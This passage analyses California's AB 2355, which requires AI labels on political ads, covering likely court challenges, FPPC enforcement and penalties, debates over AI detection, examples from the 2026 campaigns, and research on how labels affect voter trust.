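AB 2355 would be harder to strike down in full than AB 2839 was. It treats flattering and damaging fakes alike, so it has no obvious viewpoint bias, and a challenger might therefore have to show that its unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. It also does not require anyone to predict whether an ad will hurt a candidate, a requirement that was the main source of AB 2839's vagueness. A challenger could still point to the gap between the FPPC's regulation and the commissioners' narrower reading of it.

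AB 2355 looks most vulnerable when applied to satire. An obvious joke needs no label under the commissioners' reading, but Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for real. If a committee opposing a candidate for governor ran a parody as convincing as Kohls's, with a clone of the candidate's voice, AB 2355 would probably require a label, and the committee could argue that the label ruins the joke. A court could accept that argument for the parody and leave the rest of the law in place.

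### Cases in other states

Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled on bans. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on materially deceptive election media in January 2026 because it discriminated by content and speaker, according to The Washington Times (2026). An appeals court left Minnesota's ban in force while a lawsuit continues because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for it to be blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). A committee seeking a preliminary injunction against AB 2355 now, more than two years after its signing, might face the same objection. It could reply that the FPPC's regulation is new.

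Montana offers the closest parallel, because a political committee brought the case and objected to the disclaimers. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* describes a law that compels "government-drafted disclaimers" and carries civil and criminal penalties. The state's campaign regulator concluded that the AI-generated mailers in dispute were satire and needed no disclaimer, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, but the committee's lawyer said this did not protect future mailers.

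In September 2026 a federal judge ruled for the committee (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). That decision does not bind judges in California, and the challengers also argued that Montana's law discriminates by viewpoint, which would be hard to argue about AB 2355. But Montana and California are both in the Ninth Circuit, so if an appeal reached the disclaimers, the resulting precedent would bind federal courts in California.

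## Enforcement and the law's effect on campaigns and voters

AB 2355 remains in force, so a committee that leaves the AI label off a covered ad is breaking the law. The penalty could be $5,000 or several times the cost of the ad, depending on how two parts of the Political Reform Act interact.

### What a missing label can cost

The FPPC usually enforces the law through an administrative case. After a hearing under Government Code section 83116, it can fine the committee up to $5,000 per violation. It can also seek a court order requiring the committee to add the label. Omitting the label is not a misdemeanor.

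A $5,000 fine may not worry a committee much if it spends $200,000 on an ad, but the Act also allows a much larger one. California's *Government Code section 84510* allows a fine of up to three times the cost of an ad, including placement, against anyone who intentionally breaks certain rules on ad notices "for the purpose of avoiding disclosure." For a $200,000 ad, the maximum would be $600,000.

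It is unclear whether the triple fine in Section 84510 applies to a committee that deliberately omits the AI label. The section's current version dates from 2019 and does not mention the label. AB 2355 created Section 84514 and also added the label to the Act's format rules. The triple fine covers most of those rules, and a committee that deliberately omits the label arguably breaks them too. But Section 84514 lists its own remedies, which come from two other chapters of the Act and do not include the triple fine. The FPPC's 2026 regulation does not address the question.

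If the triple fine does apply, it does not cover violations of the format rule for radio and television ads that candidates and parties run in candidate races. An outside group that aired an unlabeled deepfake of a candidate could therefore owe three times the cost of the ad, while a rival candidate who aired the same deepfake could not.

Section 84510 also lets "any person" sue, and a plaintiff who wins keeps half the money. Applying it to the AI label would partly restore the private lawsuits that Carrillo removed from the bill in June 2024, after Assembly staff warned they could trigger strict scrutiny. A judge who wanted to avoid that constitutional problem would have a good reason not to apply the triple fine to labeling violations.

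### Complaints, but no known fine

Through August 2026, 20 months after the law took effect, no fine, warning or closed case over a missing AI label was publicly known. Complaints about ads from the November election could still lead to one.

The complaints that prompted the 2026 regulation alleged that campaigns had run AI-altered images without the label, but Bainbridge and Norton do not say how many complaints there were or name the campaigns. Staff at the San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego ethics commissions told FPPC staff that they had not yet encountered specific problems with the label. Perhaps local committees were complying, few of them used AI, or their use of it went unnoticed.

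The FPPC's August minutes give a much larger number, 1,052 complaints so far. That total covers every kind of violation the agency handles, from late reports to missing funding notices, so it doesn't show how many ads lacked an AI label. Enforcement chief Kendall Bonebrake told the commissioners that complaints were rising as people used AI to write them.

Cases can also take years. On the day they adopted the AI regulation, the commissioners approved the outcome of a case involving a Sonoma County deputy sheriffs' association and a committee opposing a local ballot measure. The FPPC probably opened that case in 2020, based on its number, 20/1111. Some cases move much faster, as another approved that day had a 2026 number.

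The speed of enforcement matters because a label is useful only before people vote. In the Daily Journal's *Adam Silver on policing money and ethics in California politics*, the FPPC chair said that later fines matter less than voters knowing who is behind political activity before they vote. By that standard, a court order is a better remedy than a fine. But the FPPC would have to learn of the ad, gather evidence that AI made it and persuade a judge within a few weeks to get an order in time.

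The hardest part of enforcing the law may be finding the ads that violate it. Silver encourages residents to photograph signs and ads that lack a required notice and submit them through the FPPC's website. This works for funding notices because anyone can see when one is missing, but people can tell that an AI label is missing only if they already suspect the picture is fake, which they won't if the fake is good. Bainbridge and Norton cite research showing that people overestimate their ability to spot synthetic media.

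Candidates are better placed than most people to complain about fakes of themselves, because they know what they have said. Fakes of crowds, crimes or classrooms have no equally obvious person to complain about them.

### Proving that AI made it

A candidate can testify that she never said the words in an ad, but the FPPC must also show that AI produced them, because AB 2355 does not cover fakes made without AI. A committee could claim that it hired an impressionist, or that a designer altered a photograph by hand.

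The FPPC held a public panel on this problem on 22 April 2025. In *Detecting AI in Campaign Advertisements Panel Report*, Hartman (2025) records a sharp disagreement about detection software. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has helped news organizations expose fake photographs, said the makers of fakes will inevitably win the arms race against detection. O'Brien said that soon neither people nor machines will be able to tell an AI-generated image from a real one.

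Kevin Guo, chief executive of the AI company Hive, expected its detection software to keep working. Guo said that many competitors look for telltale patterns in an image's pixels, while Hive looks at the process that produced the image. The software gives a confidence score for whether AI made an image and predicts which AI tool made it.

Guo was describing a product that Hive sells, and Hartman's summary gives no error rates for it. O'Brien made a prediction, also without figures. Hartman did not side with either of them. The report concluded that detection might not keep up with generation, that no tool was likely to be perfect, and that the FPPC would need human investigators regardless.

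Even a fairly accurate AI detector could cast suspicion on real images if the FPPC used it to screen ads. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of real images would flag about 20 out of 2,000, possibly days before an election. Using the software to decide which complaints to investigate would be safer than treating its results as proof of a violation.

O'Brien trusted human experts more than software, but said their work was too slow and expensive for the volume of AI images in circulation. That is a bigger problem for a social media company than for the FPPC, which could use experts only in the few cases where a committee denies using AI.

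The panel also discussed marking images when people make them. O'Brien thought watermarks were ineffective because people can crop them out or remove them with AI. He was more hopeful about Content Credentials, which are records attached to a file that show who made the file, when, and with which tools. But he thought they would be reliable only if the law required them and everyone who handled the file kept it secure, much as police do with criminal evidence.

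Adobe, which developed Content Credentials, sent two employees to the panel, Katie Brooke and Andrew Kaback. They said that nobody can forge the credentials, because the software that reads them would not recognize a forgery as valid. They also conceded a large gap: AI tools that have not adopted the system leave no record. Missing credentials therefore do not show whether AI was used. Credentials that are present could already help investigators, since many campaigns edit ads in Adobe programs and may have attached a record without meaning to. Hartman recommended studying whether the Legislature could and would require credentials.

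The FPPC's most practical step so far is its 2026 rule requiring committees to keep the original files they give to an AI system. An investigator who has the original photograph can often see what changed without detection software. Michael Canning of the San Francisco Ethics Commission supported the rule and said it might help the city's auditors and investigators.

It is unclear whether the FPPC will buy detection software. At the August 2026 meeting, its chief of administration, Jue Wang, confirmed that the proposed 2026–27 budget would cover "AI development costs" and staffing. The minutes contain no description of what the agency planned to develop.

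### California ads from 2026

The best-known AI ads of California's 2026 elections were plainly made with AI, so deciding whether they needed a label was harder than proving that AI was used.

Steve Hilton, who ran for governor against Xavier Becerra and lost, put out the "machine" video in July. The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) says the video shows Governor Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that chooses Becerra as his successor. Newsom tells Becerra he won't have to do anything as long as he submits to the machine. The California Courts Newsroom's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026), a short summary of the same story, calls the video "disclosed," so it seems to have carried a notice about AI, though perhaps not in the exact words California requires.

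AB 2355 applied to Hilton's campaign because he was running for state office, but it may not have required a label on this video. The video shows Newsom and Becerra saying things they never said, which is enough to require a label under the literal wording of the regulation that the FPPC adopted a month later. But few people would believe that the governor operates a giant robot, so Hilton could have left the label off under the commissioners' narrower reading.

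A second Hilton ad is a closer case. A screenshot in *Artificial intelligence flourished in California election advertising* (Amos, 2026) shows Becerra on a bed in a red robe, looking at his phone and reaching for a bowl of cereal. The brand on the box is "Fraudy Loops." The name is a joke, but the scene is otherwise believable, and a viewer scrolling past might not read the box. The news site CalMatters added its own AI label to the screenshot, so the image doesn't show whether Hilton had labeled the ad.

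Hilton posted that ad on X, where AB 2355's format rules are weakest. The rule for candidates' own social media ads mentions the notice about who paid but not the AI label. If such an ad met the legal test, it would still need a "clear and conspicuous" label under Section 84514, but the campaign would have less guidance on where to put it.

The Batman video featured Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. AB 2355 covers local races but binds only committees, so it matters who made the video. Amos attributes it to Pratt. If his campaign created or first published it, the campaign had to consider whether it needed a label. If a fan made it for free and Pratt only shared it, the law probably did not apply to either of them. Under the commissioners' reading, the video would not have needed a label because nobody would mistake Pratt for Batman. It is unclear whether it had one.

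A mailer in a school board race in a San Diego suburb showed a male candidate behind a desk and his female opponent working at a bake sale that never took place. The opponent called the image sexist. It is unclear who sent the mailer or whether it carried a label, but if a committee sent it, AB 2355 almost certainly required one. The picture showed a real person doing something she had not done, and a bake sale is ordinary enough that voters could believe the picture was real.

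A campaign in a race this small might also raise and spend too little to count as a committee. A label would have disclosed that AI had made or altered the picture, but it would not have resolved the opponent's complaint, because the picture would still have shown him behind a desk and her behind a table of cakes.

### How common AI ads have become

The best figures on AI ads are national. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made at least partly with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164 ads and nearly $80 million in spending. Its *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) raised the total to $137 million in October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that this total covered 220 ads through 11 October, and that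 the group detected less than $50,000 in spending on AI ads in the 2024 campaigns.

Republican campaigns and groups ran 81% of the 220 ads and accounted for 88% of the spending. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that Democrats paid for 12% of the ads. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the project, told Rogelberg that Republicans have a more favorable view of the technology. Only 27% of all 220 ads disclosed their use of AI.

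The 27% figure does not measure compliance, because the ads ran in 34 states and Greenwood counts only 30 states that require some kind of AI disclaimer. Many of the ads concerned federal races, which California's law does not cover, including one from the U.S. Senate race in Texas that shows an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon. The count also includes any ad that used AI for part of its images, even if the image was only a stock shot of a handshake, which would not need California's label.

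The share of all AI ads that carry a label is probably below 27%, because the search behind that figure could find labeled ads easily but may have missed convincing fakes with no label. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers and had staff flag ads that looked AI-made. They took spending estimates from AdImpact, which tracks advertising. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the ads that AB 2355 covers.

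### What the label does to trust

Campaigns have a reason to avoid the label even when an ad isn't deceptive. In Campaigns & Elections' interview with Silver, *California's Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers*, the interviewer said research by the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade group, found that adding an AI disclaimer reduced trust in an otherwise identical ad. Silver said the disclaimer affects at least some voters and becomes "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker."

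The result is plausible, but neither of them said how many people took part, how the researchers chose them or how much trust fell. The AAPC's members make political ads for a living, so they have an interest in showing that labels are harmful. This evidence is not enough to tell whether California's label changes votes or only makes viewers slightly warier.

A loss of trust is appropriate when an ad shows an opponent saying something they never said, but it harms an honest campaign that uses AI to illustrate something true. A useful experiment would add the label to both misleading and accurate ads. If trust fell by the same amount for both, the label would be penalizing the use of AI without helping voters tell accurate ads from misleading ones.

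It can be hard to say which campaigns use AI honestly. A candidate who loses her voice might have AI read her own script in a clone of it. The ad would probably need a label because she never spoke the words, even though the message is hers. In a poll by the AAPC's foundation, which Greenwood reports, 84% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. The candidate might see the label as an unfair punishment, but most of those voters would presumably want to know the voice was generated. A larger share of those polled, about 95%, said it was unacceptable to make a deepfake video of an opponent saying something they never said.

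Another AAPC survey found that 83% of political professionals used AI for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. But much of that work is writing scripts and fundraising emails or analyzing data, none of which requires a label in California, so the law burdens campaigns less than their use of AI might suggest. The burden falls mainly on campaigns that use realistic AI images or voices, and on those that label harmless ads because they are unsure of the rules.

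The label's value to voters depends on whether it changes what they believe. Ridout warned that people may recognize an ad as AI-made and still absorb its misinformation. He also worried that voters might give up and believe nothing. Labels could reduce that distrust if people learned to treat unlabeled ads as real, but nearly every committee would have to comply. If compliance were patchy, people who trusted unlabeled ads would be more easily fooled by unlabeled fakes.

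Compliance in turn depends on the size of the fine. The 220 ads in the Wesleyan count cost an average of about $620,000 each. If the label made an ad of that size 5% less effective, the loss would be worth about $31,000. Leaving the label off would then be cheaper even if a $5,000 fine were certain, unless the FPPC counted several violations or the bad publicity did more damage than the fine. If the triple fine applied, the committee would risk about $1.9 million, and even a one-in-60 chance of paying it would cancel the savings.
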